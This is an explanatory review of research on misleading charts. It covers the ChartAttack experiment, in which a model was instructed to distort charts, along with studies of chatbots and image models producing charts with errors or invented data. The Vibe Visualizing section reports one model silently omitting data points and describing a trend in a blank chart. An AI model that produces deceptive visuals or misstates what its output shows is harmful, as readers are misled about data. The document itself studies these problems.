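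One of these charts came from a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts. It showed more cases among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people, and someone used it to argue that the vaccinated were "super-spreaders". This doesn't follow, because when most people are vaccinated, they can account for most of the cases even if their risk is lower. In a town of 1,000 people where 900 are vaccinated, if 5% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated caught the disease, there would be 45 vaccinated cases and 20 unvaccinated ones. A bar chart of those numbers would be accurate, even though vaccinated people had only a quarter of the risk. The CDC explained this in its report, but the chart circulated without the explanation.

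Other posts relied on an arbitrary threshold. One used a pie chart to argue that Covid was not a serious problem because it caused "only" 1 in 23 deaths in the UK. The chart can't settle the argument because it doesn't show how many deaths would be serious.

Only ten posts clearly misread their chart. In one, a dual-axis chart showed Covid cases in Kansas counties with and without mask mandates. One axis ran from 15 to 25 cases per 100,000 people for counties with mandates, and the other ran from 4 to 14 for the rest. Counties with mandates had more cases, but their line was lower on the page, and the person who posted the chart used it to argue for masks.

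Misreadings may be rare in these posts partly because people who write about a chart have probably looked at it longer than most people who scroll past it. Other readers can also use the correct labels on a badly drawn chart to expose the mistake. The Visualization Design Lab (2023), the research group behind the study, recalls a badly designed CNBC chart that drew thousands of replies, nearly all about its design. Critics have fewer visible flaws to point out when a well-drawn chart accompanies a bad argument.

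A reasoning error doesn't make a conclusion false. A quarter of the posts with errors supported accepted ways of preventing or treating Covid. One argued that vaccines work because only one of 102,000 vaccinated people had died. Vaccines do work, but the chart was poor evidence for that because the post didn't give the death rate among unvaccinated people. The study can't show whether any of the charts changed anyone's opinion, because many of the people who posted them may have already made up their minds.

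More recent work supports the finding that the problem often lies outside the chart itself. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 700 claims based on data, including 200 that earlier researchers had collected along with their charts. Of those 200, 41.9% had text that did not match the chart and 23.8% made an unjustified causal claim. This evidence is not fully independent of Lisnic and colleagues' work, because half of the 200 apparently came from their collection.

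Fu and colleagues also identify a tactic they call scope dilution, which makes a problem look small by comparing it with something huge. Examples include presenting Covid deaths as a fraction of the whole population and comparing recent warming with temperature changes over millions of years. Charts that make this argument often compress the axis too, but redrawing the axis would not fix the comparison.

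### What experiments on design misleaders leave out

Most experiments test whether people can read what a chart shows, but a reasoning misleader affects what they conclude from it. Someone who looks at the invented vaccine chart and answers that there were more cases among vaccinated people is correct. Their mistake is to conclude from this that vaccination increases the risk. An experiment that tested only whether people read the chart correctly would miss that mistake.

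CALVI comes closer than most tests to measuring whether misleading charts change opinions, because it includes charts that show selected data or give raw counts where readers need rates. But its topics are invented and people respond by choosing an answer, so it doesn't measure whether they would adopt a chart's conclusion or act on it.

Invented subjects also remove the influence of existing opinions. In the 2019 title experiment, Kong and colleagues found that people were more likely to call the refugee information biased when its title conflicted with their views. Someone who already distrusts vaccines may therefore examine the Barnstable chart less carefully than someone who trusts them. A study about Bluebeaks can't measure that difference.

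Charts with reasoning misleaders are also harder to match with honest versions. An experimenter can correct a truncated axis by redrawing the same data, but an honest version of the vaccine chart has to add the numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and an honest version of the tweet comparing two summers has to add the months between them. Experts may disagree about how much context a fair chart needs, and adding more can make the chart harder to read.

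Giving a person's chart and an AI model's chart the same title is the right way to compare their designs, but it removes any difference in how people and models write titles. If a model draws an accurate chart and gives it a title that the data don't support, replacing the title removes the only misleading part. A second comparison should therefore keep each chart's original text and ask readers whether they believe the claim, before and after they see the chart.

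## Human readers tested on charts that a model made misleading

In 2026, ChartAttack's developers tested human readers on misleading charts made by the system, which uses an AI model to alter the design of ordinary bar and line charts without changing the underlying data. Readers were 16 percentage points less accurate on the altered charts. In Rho and colleagues' ranking experiment, the drop was 41 points for misleading charts made by people. The two experiments also differed in their readers, questions and time limits, which may explain some of the gap.

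### The experiment

The developers recruited 48 adults through Prolific and split them into two groups of 24. Half of each group had a bachelor's degree, and the other half had gone no further than high school. Everyone had at least 100 earlier submissions on the platform and an approval rate of 95% or more. They earned €10 an hour for a session of about an hour.

In the first phase, both groups answered questions about 25 honest charts, so the developers could check that the groups read charts about equally well. In the second phase, each person answered questions about 30 more charts, which were honest for one group and misleading for the other. Participants typed each answer as a number or a single word, and the instructions recommended about a minute per chart.

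| Phase | Group that saw only honest charts | Group that saw misleading charts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (25 honest charts) | 85.2% correct | 88.3% correct |
| 2 (30 charts) | 88.3% correct | 71.9% correct |

In the second phase, misleading charts lowered accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. On average, people got 3.5 of the 30 questions wrong with honest charts and 8.4 wrong with misleading ones.

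The raw odds ratio follows from the same two percentages:

- Odds of a correct answer with misleading charts: 71.9 ÷ 28.1 = 2.56
- Odds of a correct answer with honest charts: 88.3 ÷ 11.7 = 7.55
- Odds ratio (misleading ÷ honest): 2.56 ÷ 7.55, or about 0.34

The published odds ratio, in the same order, is 0.266 (95% interval 0.197 to 0.357). It is lower than 0.34 mainly because the developers adjusted for how well each person did in the first phase, when the group that later saw misleading charts had odds of a correct answer 1.31 times as high as the other group's. Dividing 0.34 by 1.31 gives 0.26, close to the published figure. If that early lead reflects real skill, the 16.4-point drop is a slight underestimate, because the group went from 3.1 points ahead to 16.4 points behind, a swing of 19.5 points.

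An odds ratio of 0.266 means the odds of a correct answer were 73% lower, but the number of correct answers fell by only 19%.

The first version of the paper reported a pilot with six people in each group, in which accuracy fell 20.2 points, from 71.2% on honest charts to 51% on misleading ones. The later experiment had four times as many people, so its figures are the ones to use. The pilot's drop was larger in percentage points, but its odds ratio (misleading ÷ honest) was about 0.42, a weaker effect than the later experiment's 0.34. The two measures rank the effects differently because the pilot's readers made many more mistakes on honest charts.

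Education made no clear difference in the later experiment, but skill at reading charts did. Someone who scored 10 points higher in the first phase had about 1.5 times the odds of answering each later question correctly. CALVI showed a similar pattern.

### What the accuracy drop includes

The published interval allows for differences between readers but not for the choice of charts. The 30 charts were a small sample of what the model could produce, and another 30 might have misled more or fewer readers.

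The drop also includes errors from both deception and confusion. The developers reported how often people were wrong but not how often they gave the answer that the distortion suggested. When AI models read charts from the same system, most of their new errors were wrong answers other than that one. The developers also warn that the plotting software may have caused some mistakes by making numbers hard to find, since it can produce 3D charts that are hard to read or leave number labels off dual-axis charts.

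Three of the 30 charts had bars or lines out of proportion to their values, which makes the charts false even though the underlying data were true. The other 27 plotted their data faithfully.

### Why the figures for single techniques are not deception rates

The developers also published an odds ratio for every technique except 3D charts, which therefore appear to be the group the regression compared the others with.

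| Technique | Charts | Published odds ratio, technique ÷ 3D (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed axis | 5 | 0.39 (0.18 to 0.83) |
| Logarithmic scale | 5 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.24) |
| 3D effect | 3 | Comparison group |
| Axis range too wide | 3 | 0.46 (0.22 to 0.97) |
| Shapes out of scale | 3 | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.68) |
| Dual axes | 2 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.25) |
| Truncated axis | 2 | 1.11 (0.24 to 5.15) |
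| Confusing order | 2 | 0.23 (0.11 to 0.51) |
| Unsuitable stacking | 2 | 0.48 (0.18 to 1.28) |
| Poor colours | 2 | 0.39 (0.16 to 0.98) |
| Unsuitable line chart | 1 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.24) |

The figures in this table describe how hard each technique's questions were for both groups together, so they don't show whether dual axes deceive more people than truncated axes. The regression has one term for whether a person saw misleading charts and a separate term for each technique, with no interaction between the two. It therefore assumes that every technique multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same 0.266. The figure for dual axes reflects all the answers to those two questions, including those from people who saw honest charts without dual axes.

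Suppose readers answer 60% of the questions about technique A correctly with the honest charts and 55% with the misleading ones. For technique B, they score 98% and 60%. B is much more deceptive, because it lowers accuracy by 38 points and A lowers it by only 5. But average accuracy across the two groups is 57.5% for A and 79% for B, so a regression like this one would give A the worse figure.

Adding an interaction would solve that problem but not the shortage of charts. The lowest odds ratio in the table comes from one chart and one question, which may have been unusually hard. The developers say that these figures are not definitive estimates for each technique.

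### Comparing the drop with human-made charts

Readers were almost equally accurate on honest charts in Rho and colleagues' experiment and in the ChartAttack experiment, which makes the two drops in accuracy easier to compare.

| | Rho and colleagues | ChartAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the misleading charts | Researchers | AI model |
| Readers | 68 students at one university | 48 adults from Prolific |
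| Accuracy on honest charts | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy on misleading charts | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Accuracy drop | 40.8 points | 16.4 points |
| Raw odds ratio (misleading ÷ honest) | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Time per chart | About 13 seconds | About a minute recommended |

The results for human-made charts suggest that the model chose stronger techniques, which would not explain the smaller drop. Twenty of ChartAttack's 30 misleading charts used a technique that at least roughly matched one Rho and colleagues had tested.

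| Technique | ChartAttack charts | Accuracy drop in Rho and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed axis | 5 | 80.5 points |
| Logarithmic scale | 5 | 61.4 points |
| 3D bars | 3 | 37.7 points |
| Axis range too wide | 3 | −1.9 points |
| Dual axes | 2 | 64.7 points |
| Truncated axis | 2 | 25.7 points |

If each technique had lowered accuracy as much as it did in the earlier experiment, the average drop on these 20 charts would have been about 50 points. Even if the other ten charts had misled nobody, the average drop across all 30 would have been 33 points, twice what the developers found. Knowing which techniques a model used was therefore not enough to predict how many people its charts would mislead.

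The techniques match only loosely. Rho and colleagues reversed the vertical axis of line charts, while three of ChartAttack's five reversed charts were bar charts. Bars that hang from the top of a chart may look odd enough to make readers check the axis. Rho and colleagues also tested logarithmic scales on scatterplots, which ChartAttack does not make.

The difference in questions probably matters more. Rho and colleagues designed their questions to test each distortion. ChartAttack's questions came from general collections for testing how well AI models read charts, and readers could answer some of them by finding a label, even if the axis was distorted.

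ChartAttack's readers also had more reason to be careful. They had an approval record to protect and a recommended time of one minute per chart, while the students in the earlier experiment were told to work quickly. But the 25 honest charts in the first phase may have led ChartAttack's readers to expect honest charts in the second. Some probably became suspicious as they saw more misleading ones, but the published averages don't show whether errors became less common.

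Nesta's *Can AI models be trained to assess the accuracy of charts?* describes experiments in which a team led from King's College London recruited 12,179 people from three online platforms. In the first stage, people rated doughnut charts the most readable on one platform, bar charts on another and pie charts on the third, Prolific. The ratings didn't test how accurately people read the charts, but they are a reason not to assume that a result from one group of readers will hold for another.

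The ChartAttack experiment shows that a model can make charts that mislead people. None of its groups saw misleading charts made by people, so it can't show which kind is more misleading. No published experiment appears to have tested both kinds on the same readers under the same conditions.

### The same-picture argument

Without a direct comparison, the main reason to expect equal rates of deception is that a picture has the same effect whoever drew it. The full argument has four premises and two conclusions:

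1. What a reader concludes from a chart depends on what is on the page and what the reader brings to it, such as knowledge, habits and a question to answer.
2. Two identical charts with identical text put the same thing on the page.
3. Readers who don't know or guess who made a chart can't be influenced by that knowledge.
4. Identical charts therefore mislead similar readers equally often, whoever made them.
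5. AI models and people make the same kinds of misleading chart.
6. AI-made misleading charts therefore deceive readers as often as human-made ones.

The first conclusion, in step 4, is hard to dispute. It is useful because if a model reproduces a chart that has already misled people in an experiment, researchers can tell that the copy is misleading without repeating the experiment.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 5. Models and people could use the same techniques in different proportions, distort charts by different amounts, or differ in how well they match the distortion to the reader's question. Sorting charts into broad types doesn't account for these differences, because Verma and Fan's results suggest that two truncated bar charts may mislead very different numbers of people.

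Step 3 can also fail, since many readers will know or suspect that AI made a chart.

### Choice of technique

The model behind ChartAttack used misleading techniques in different proportions from those in the human-made charts that Lo and colleagues collected. The developers drew the 30 test charts at random, keeping the proportions of techniques the same as in the model's output.

| Technique | Share of Lo and colleagues' 1,143 faulty charts | Share of ChartAttack's 30 charts |
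|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | 15% | 7% |
| Dual axes | 7% | 7% |
| Reversed axis | 2% | 17% |

If each of these three techniques lowered accuracy as much as it did in Rho and colleagues' experiment, human-made charts that use one of them would lower accuracy by about 41 points on average, and the model's would lower it by about 65. The model's figure is higher because more than half of its charts in this group have reversed axes. AI-made charts could therefore be more deceptive on average because of the techniques the model chooses, even if each technique misleads the same number of people whoever uses it.

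These percentages are a poor guide to AI-made charts in general. The developers told the model to mislead, and it worked from a fixed list of techniques. Lo and colleagues' collection contains only charts whose faults somebody noticed, so it leaves out the human-made charts that deceived everyone who saw them.

A model that nobody has asked to mislead may produce yet another mix of flaws. *When AI Lies with Charts* (2026) examines 100 infographics made with Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator, and finds a misleading element in 99 of them. Design errors were about as common as in Lo and colleagues' collection, but faulty data and internal inconsistencies stood out. Experiments on reversed and truncated axes can't show how invented numbers affect readers.

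### Fit to the question

How many readers a distortion misleads depends on what they want to find out, as with the uneven axis of the GDP chart. If a reversed axis lowered accuracy by 80 points on questions about the trend and 5 points on questions about a single value, the average drop would be about 24 points when a quarter of readers asked about the trend and the rest about a single value. AI models reading ChartAttack's charts also lost more accuracy on questions about proportions and shapes than on questions they could answer from a label.

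People who publish a misleading chart to support an argument know which conclusion they want readers to reach, and a model can distort a chart to support that conclusion if its user states it. But when a model reverses an axis by accident, the distortion may have nothing to do with what readers want to know. A fair comparison would have to separate deliberate distortions from accidental ones for both people and AI.

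### Visual polish

AI tools can give any chart a professional finish, which might make readers less suspicious. The evidence on whether polish increases trust is mixed. *Quantifying Visualization Vibes* (2025) cites research in which people rated more beautiful visualisations as more trustworthy. But some people interviewed for the paper thought very well-designed graphs looked like advertisements and distrusted them, and assumed that scientists had made the uglier ones. Trust also depended on what readers inferred about the maker's skill, values and intentions.

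A polished design may therefore make a misleading chart more convincing in some settings, such as a company report, and less convincing in others, such as a post about vaccines.

Novices who make their own charts with AI may be especially quick to trust them. Participants in *Vibe Visualizing* trusted ChatGPT's charts partly because they looked clear, and seven took ChatGPT's ability to follow instructions as a sign that it was trustworthy. Neither is good evidence that a chart is accurate, because a clear chart can have a reversed axis and a model that follows instructions well will also follow bad ones. One participant asked for two variables on different axes to reduce clutter, and the resulting chart was unusable.

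None of this research measured whether polish makes people misread a chart more often. ChartAttack can't show whether it does, because it used the same ordinary plotting software for all its charts, misleading or not.

### When readers know that AI drew the chart

Participants in ChartAttack were told in the instructions that a large language model had generated the charts. They still made many more errors on the misleading ones. Knowing the source may have made them more or less careful, but both groups received the same instructions, so the experiment can't isolate that effect.

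Two studies have changed only the stated source of a visualisation. *Vis Ex Machina* (Zehrung, Correll and colleagues, 2021) asked 114 people to prepare a pitch for a new film using charts about past films. Each person saw two panels of six charts, one labelled "Human-Curated" and the other "Algorithmically-Generated". The researchers had made all the charts themselves and assigned the labels at random.

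Before choosing a panel, 60% of participants said they preferred song recommendations from people, 15% preferred algorithms and 25% had no preference. The question was about songs because few people had experience of chart recommendations. Participants then split almost evenly between the two labels. Of those who had preferred people, 58% chose the panel with the human label, which is close enough to half that chance could explain it.

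Most participants seem to have cared more about the charts' content than their source. Of the 112 explanations analysed, 60 mentioned the information in the charts and 22 mentioned trust in the source. Participants differed on which source they trusted. One chose the algorithm's panel because the human one "may have some mistakes in it", while others wanted a human touch.

The experiment suggests that a label has little effect on which charts people choose to use, although with only 114 participants it could have missed a moderate effect. It did not test whether participants read the charts correctly, and none of the charts was designed to mislead. It also predates the tools that most people now think of as AI.

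Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, found a clearer penalty for AI among experts. They showed 95 visualisation researchers, practitioners and scientists 15 changes to a 3D picture of a teapot, such as new lighting, smoothing or an altered shape. The experts rated how acceptable each change would be if a person made it, then if an AI system did. On average, they rated all 15 changes less acceptable from AI. The gap was widest for the changes they accepted most readily from people, and small for those they disliked from anyone.

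Every expert rated the human versions first, so they could easily tell that the study was comparing people with AI, and this may have exaggerated the gap. Their comments suggest another explanation, which is that they assumed a human designer had intentions, accountability and knowledge of the subject, while an AI system might invent things. These assumptions are about the risk of error in charts they can't check, and don't show that the experts would be any better at noticing an error in the chart in front of them.

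Studies of text have separated the effect of the true source from the effect of the label, but no study of charts appears to have done so. Zehrung and colleagues describe an experiment by Graefe and others that varied both the actual and the stated author of news articles. Labelling an article as human-written improved its ratings slightly, but the actual author had a larger effect, and readers generally found the computer-written articles more credible. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. People trusted the AI-generated information more, whatever its label, but they also trusted information more when it was labelled as human rather than AI.

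If charts work the same way, readers could trust AI-made charts more than human-made ones until they are told the source. An experiment that used only charts labelled with their source would miss this.

Lower trust in a source doesn't always make its message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no source. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the AI label did not reduce the effect.

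Labels may matter more where readers see human and AI work side by side. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed they were reading a mix of AI and human writing. A social media feed with many charts is closer to that situation than an experiment in which every chart comes from the same source.

Even then, readers mainly use a label to decide whom to distrust. Horst Görtz Institute's *AI Labels in Practice* describes an experiment in which 1,342 people judged whether claims shown with real or AI-generated images were true. The labels did not make people pay more attention to a claim's accuracy. People tended to judge by whether a label was present, which had side effects for true claims with AI-generated images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews research on headlines in which AI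 labels reduced trust even when the headline was true.

The Debrief, however, reports on a study in which an AI label could make false claims seem more factual, because some people associate machines with objectivity. The King's College London team found that when people heard a verdict on a chart before judging the chart themselves, other people's opinions influenced them slightly more than an AI's. When they heard the verdict afterwards, the AI's was more likely to change their minds.

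To protect readers from a misleading chart, a label saying that AI made it has to make them check the axis. If the label only makes them trust every AI-made chart a little less, they will doubt the honest ones too and still mistake a rise for a fall when the axis is reversed.

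## Charts with errors or invented data from AI systems

ChartAttack's model distorted its charts because its developers had told it to. AI systems can also produce inaccurate charts when users want accurate ones, as most do. The likely errors depend on how the system makes the chart.

### Plotting code and generated images

Chatbots often make charts by writing a short program that uses a plotting library such as Matplotlib. The library calculates the height of each bar from the values in the program, so if the values are 20 and 40 and the axis starts at zero, the second bar is exactly twice as tall as the first. The model can still choose a bad axis range or enter the wrong numbers, which the library will plot as given.

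An image model produces the whole chart as pixels, including the text. It has learned from examples what charts look like, but it doesn't calculate a bar's height from its value. The "40" above a bar and the bar itself are separate parts of the picture, so the model can get one right and the other wrong.

Some systems combine the two methods. *ArtChart* (2026) describes one that makes decorative charts for uses such as journalism and advertising. The system first draws the data as a plain grey chart without text, then makes the image model follow those shapes. This bases the shapes on the data again, but only for bar, pie and area charts.

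### Well-drawn charts of the wrong numbers

A chart made with code can look fine but plot the wrong data. *DEEPCHART* (2026) tested whether language models could find values in source material, do any necessary calculations and plot the results. In the part that required reasoning about images as well as text, the models' code ran successfully 78% of the time on average. But the charts' data scored only 0.15 out of 1 for values taken from the sources and 0.28 for values calculated from them.

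On scientific material, the models scored 0.69 for finding the source values but only 0.24 for using those values to calculate the quantities the chart needed.

AI research assistants, which search for sources and write illustrated reports, have a similar problem. *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research* (2026) checked the numbers in their charts against the sources the assistants provided and the open web. For the best assistant, it confirmed 86% of values and could not find another 12% in either place. If the unconfirmed values were scattered at random, only about 22% of ten-value charts would be fully confirmed. They probably cluster in certain charts, so the real share is likely higher.

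A value that the auditors couldn't find isn't necessarily invented, but a reader who tries to check it won't find it either. A link to a source also doesn't guarantee that the plotted values are correct. Several of the other systems provided valid sources about as often as the best one, yet far fewer of their plotted values were correct.

### What novices got from ChatGPT

*Vibe Visualizing* is the most detailed study of people who ask a chatbot for charts. Its 20 participants were aged 18 to 30 and had no experience with charting tools, including Excel. Each received a data set about films or cars and used ChatGPT, with no time limit, for three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres do best. The 60 sessions produced 178 charts, and three researchers with design experience checked them for flaws.

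| Problem | Number found |
|---|---|
| Missing units | 70 |
| Labels that did not suit the data, such as scientific notation for money | 68 |
| Truncated axis | 50 |
| Unusable chart | 22 |
| Chart that was hard to use | 20 |
| Clutter that could be fixed | 20 |

The charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each. Some of the truncated axes may have been harmless, because several of the tasks suited scatterplots or line charts, whose axes don't always need to start at zero. Missing units inconvenience readers more often than they mislead them.

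At the end of each session, participants wrote down three to five insights from their charts. The researchers found that 11 were factually wrong, or about 4% to 6% of the 180 to 300 insights that 60 sessions would have produced. This may be the closest we have to a measure of how often a chatbot's accidental flaws mislead the person who asked for the chart.

The error rate is low compared with the accuracy drops in most experiments, but participants chose what to write about and could stick to what was obvious. They could also copy ChatGPT's own insights, although none of the 11 wrong ones was copied. Ten of the 11 came from charts with design problems, but flawed charts were so common that many of the correct insights must have come from them too. The study had no group that used good charts, so it can't show how many of the errors the flaws caused.

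### A choice that reverses the trend

A more worrying case involved two participants who asked about film budgets and earnings over time. ChatGPT gave them line charts with almost identical designs and opposite trends, because it had plotted the average for each year in one and the total in the other. Invented figures show how this can happen:

| Year | Films | Average earnings per film | Total earnings |
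|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $50 million | $500 million |
| 2 | 20 | $40 million | $800 million |

A line chart of the averages falls by 20%, and a line chart of the totals rises by 60%. Both plot true values on an ordinary axis. If a chart is labeled only "earnings", readers can't tell whether it shows averages or totals, and those who see only one of the charts have no reason to ask.

The participants were often unaware that ChatGPT had made a choice for them. A human analyst who makes the same choice can also forget to mention it, but at least knows about it.

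### Why clear charts earned trust

Participants rated their confidence in ChatGPT's output at 3.73 and their satisfaction at 3.93 on five-point scales. Eight expressed some scepticism in the interviews, but the researchers found only three attempts to check the data across all 60 sessions. These mostly involved asking ChatGPT which formula or type of average it had used.

Eight participants seemed to trust the charts because they looked clear. One of them described a chart as "very understandable, clear and easy to understand" and reported high trust, although that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws each. Some participants used "visually clear" to mean that they could read the labels and see the marks, which a novice can judge at a glance. These participants lacked the knowledge to judge whether the program had averaged the right column, and they couldn't have seen the answer in the chart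 itself.

ChatGPT did not identify any of the 42 unusable or hard-to-use charts as faulty. It suggested an improvement for 30 of them but presented it as optional. When participants noticed clutter and asked ChatGPT to remove it, 11 of 16 attempts failed.

The researchers also gave each session's opening request to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then the default models in Google's and Anthropic's chatbots. Their charts averaged 0.72 and 1.05 flaws, respectively, compared with 2.47 for ChatGPT's first responses. But Claude often left out data points without saying so, and once described a "strong downward slope" in a blank chart. Missing points are harder to notice than a blank chart, so a count of visible flaws may make a model look safer than it is.

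### Half of the best model's infographics had an error

Charts are harder for image models, which have to draw each value to scale without calculating its size. In *IGENBENCH*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models on infographics, which combine charts with text, icons and illustrations. They selected 600 infographics, covering 30 types, from about 42,000 real ones. For each, they wrote a request that described the design and included the full data table, so the models did not have to find any numbers.

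They then broke each request down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the title was right or whether the sizes matched the values. There were 5,259 questions, or about nine per infographic. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered them from the finished image, and anything ambiguous counted as a failure.

| What the questions checked | Nano Banana Pro | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
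| Every data item is present | 84% | 21% |
| Sizes match the values | 86% | 26% |
| Items are in the right order | 90% | 27% |
| Bars, dots and other marks are right | 87% | 35% |
| Notes and number labels are right | 93% | 40% |
| Axes are right | 93% | 40% |
| Legend is right | 96% | 46% |
| Chart type is right | 92% | 49% |
| Title is right | 98% | 54% |
| Decorations are right | 94% | 66% |

Google's Nano Banana Pro scored far higher than the rest. It passed 90% of all the questions, but only 49% of its infographics passed every question. GPT-Image-1.5 came second on that stricter measure, with 12%.

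The 49% is lower than the 90% mostly because it counts only infographics that get all nine questions right. A model that passes each question 90% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get all nine right only about 39% of the time. Nano Banana Pro reached 49% because some of its errors fell in the same infographics.

The 51% failure rate for its infographics doesn't measure how many were false charts, because an infographic could fail over a missing icon, which misleads nobody. The most relevant figure is probably the model's 14% failure rate on questions about size. When asked for 15 bubbles showing the most visited websites, the model drew 16, some in the wrong colours, but a reader could still find the image convincing.

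The automatic checker adds some uncertainty. Tang and colleagues compared its scores with those of human experts on 100 random batches of 25 examples and found a correlation of 0.90. The checker and the experts therefore broadly agreed on which batches were better, but the correlation doesn't show how often they disagreed about a single question. Even if the checker wrongly failed only 3% of correct details, nearly a quarter of flawless infographics would fail at least one question. It may also have missed real errors, which would make the infographics seem more accurate than they were.

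*When AI Lies with Charts* reported a much worse result for the same model, finding a misleading element in 99 of 100 infographics. The two results measure different things. An infographic can meet every requirement in its request and still have a misleading design.

### Newer image models

Image models have improved since then, although the newer results don't use the same test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChartGalaxy++*, gave 11 models detailed plans for infographics, listing each element with its position, size and relation to the others. They then measured how closely the finished images followed the plans. These scores are out of 100:

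| Model | Overall | Text | Position and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 69.3 | 86.2 | 43.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 68.5 | 86.2 | 39.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.4 | 89.4 | 39.2 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 61.7 | 85.6 | 38.1 |

All four models reproduced text much better than position and size, as expected if they draw the numbers and the shapes separately. But the measure also penalises harmless changes. If a model draws a whole bar chart slightly too far to the left, every bar loses marks even though the proportions are still correct. The scores therefore can't show whether the newer models would beat 49% on Tang and colleagues' test.

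Editing an existing chart tests more directly whether a model keeps the chart's shapes consistent with its numbers. *ChartSync* (2026) gives a model a score of zero for this consistency if it changes a number but leaves the bar unchanged. Nano Banana Pro passed one example that required changing two values by 5 and resizing the matching parts of a bar.

*PaintBench* (2026) uses a stricter test. It includes 600 chart edits, such as adding a bar or sorting the bars by height, and scores how well the result overlaps with the correct one. Nano Banana 2 came first with 15.9%, followed by GPT-Image-2 with 15.6%. Nano Banana 2 scored 32.3% on adding a bar, compared with 0.3% for the original Nano Banana. A slightly misplaced bar can lose most of the marks without misleading anyone, so these scores measure precision more than deception. The best image models can evidently match shapes to numbers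 some of the time, but readers can't tell when they have done so.

### What a careful reader can recover

Nearly all the experiments on misleading chart design used charts that plotted accurate data, so a careful reader could usually recover the true values. Even a skilled reader can't do this from the chart alone when the plotted data are wrong or invented.

AI systems produce several kinds of error between these two extremes:

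| Problem | Example | Can a careful reader notice it? | Can the reader recover the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted design, true values | Truncated axis | Yes | Yes |
| Labels and shapes disagree | Bar labelled 40 but drawn as 60 | Yes, by comparing them | Only by guessing which is right |
| Undisclosed calculation | Total earnings labelled "earnings" | Rarely | No |
| Missing or extra items | 16 bubbles instead of 15 | Only with outside knowledge | No |
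| Invented numbers, drawn to scale | Chart of made-up sales | Only with outside knowledge | No |

Good chart readers may form a more precise false belief from an invented chart than poor readers do. Suppose 41% of a town's residents support a new bypass, but a chart shows 62%. A careful reader will remember 62%, while someone who only glances at it may remember "about half", which is closer to the truth. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to assume that people who resist truncated axes will also resist invented data.

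### Pie charts that contradict themselves

The closest evidence on how people read false charts comes from two items in CALVI, for which Ge and colleagues drew pie charts whose slices did not match their percentage labels. One showed the market shares of phone brands. Brand A was labeled 40%, but its slice took up more than half of the pie, and the question was whether it had more than half of the market. The other showed how many cars households owned, and the question was whether more households had one car than two.

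| Answer | Phone brands (124 people) | Household cars (146 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the labels | 86 (69%) | 131 (90%) |
| Followed the slices | 22 (18%) | 7 (5%) |
| "Cannot be inferred" | 16 (13%) | 8 (5%) |

Ge and colleagues count only the last answer as correct, because a chart that contradicts itself isn't reliable evidence for either conclusion. They asked people who chose another answer to explain their choice. Only a small fraction acknowledged the conflict, and none of them gave a convincing reason for trusting one part of the chart over the other.

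When a pie chart's labels and slices disagree, the share of readers it misleads depends on which is correct, even though the chart and the question stay the same. In the phone brands chart, the slices mislead 18% of readers if the labels are correct, and the labels mislead 69% if the slices are correct. For the household cars chart, the figures are 5% and 90%.

This may be mildly reassuring about image models, which reproduce text better than sizes. When the two disagree, the label is probably right more often than the shape, so most readers in this experiment would have reached the correct answer, though only by luck. But a wrong number above a well-drawn bar could mislead nearly everyone.

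Two pie charts are too few to support a general rule. More people followed the slices in the phone question, perhaps because it's easy to see whether a slice fills half a pie. Readers also had a question to answer, which led them to check the labels. Someone scrolling past the same pie chart might notice only that one brand dominates. As with truncated bars, a reader might give the right number and still remember the difference as larger than it is.

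A third CALVI item was a line chart whose title described a decrease in the number of tourists, although the line went up. Of 141 people, 134 answered based on the line, 5 answered based on the title, and 2 said the trend could not be inferred. Most of the 134 had not noticed the conflict at first. Ge and colleagues removed the item because it didn't measure whether people could be misled.

Kong and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's memory of a chart often matched its title. People may rely on the data when answering questions about a chart and on the title when recalling it later. Readers could therefore answer questions about an AI-made chart correctly and still be misled later by their memory of its wrong title.

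### Recognising a synthetic image

Image models can also invent a whole document around a chart. For *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT Image 2 to make 600 images that look like evidence. A hundred are charts, dashboards, rankings and similar displays, and the rest imitate news pages, official notices, app screens, certificates, receipts and exam papers. One prompt was for a sales dashboard for new-energy vehicles, with headline figures, trend charts and a ranking table. Some images look like clean screenshots, while others imitate scans, faxes or photos of a screen, so a viewer could blame blurred details on the copying.

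Twenty university students tried to tell the synthetic images from real ones. The test contained 100 of each, and five students judged each image.

| | Synthetic images identified | Real images wrongly called synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 60.2% | 35.8% |
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% |

The 63% is the share of synthetic images that a majority of the five students identified. Individual students correctly classified 62% of all the images, synthetic and real, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Mislabeled real images matter because a student could identify every synthetic image by labeling all the images synthetic. One student identified 76% of the synthetic images but also labeled 68% of the real ones synthetic, which is barely better than guessing.

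Yang and colleagues did not report the students' results for charts separately. They also altered some of the real images, for example by making them look like faxes, which may have caused some of the false alarms.

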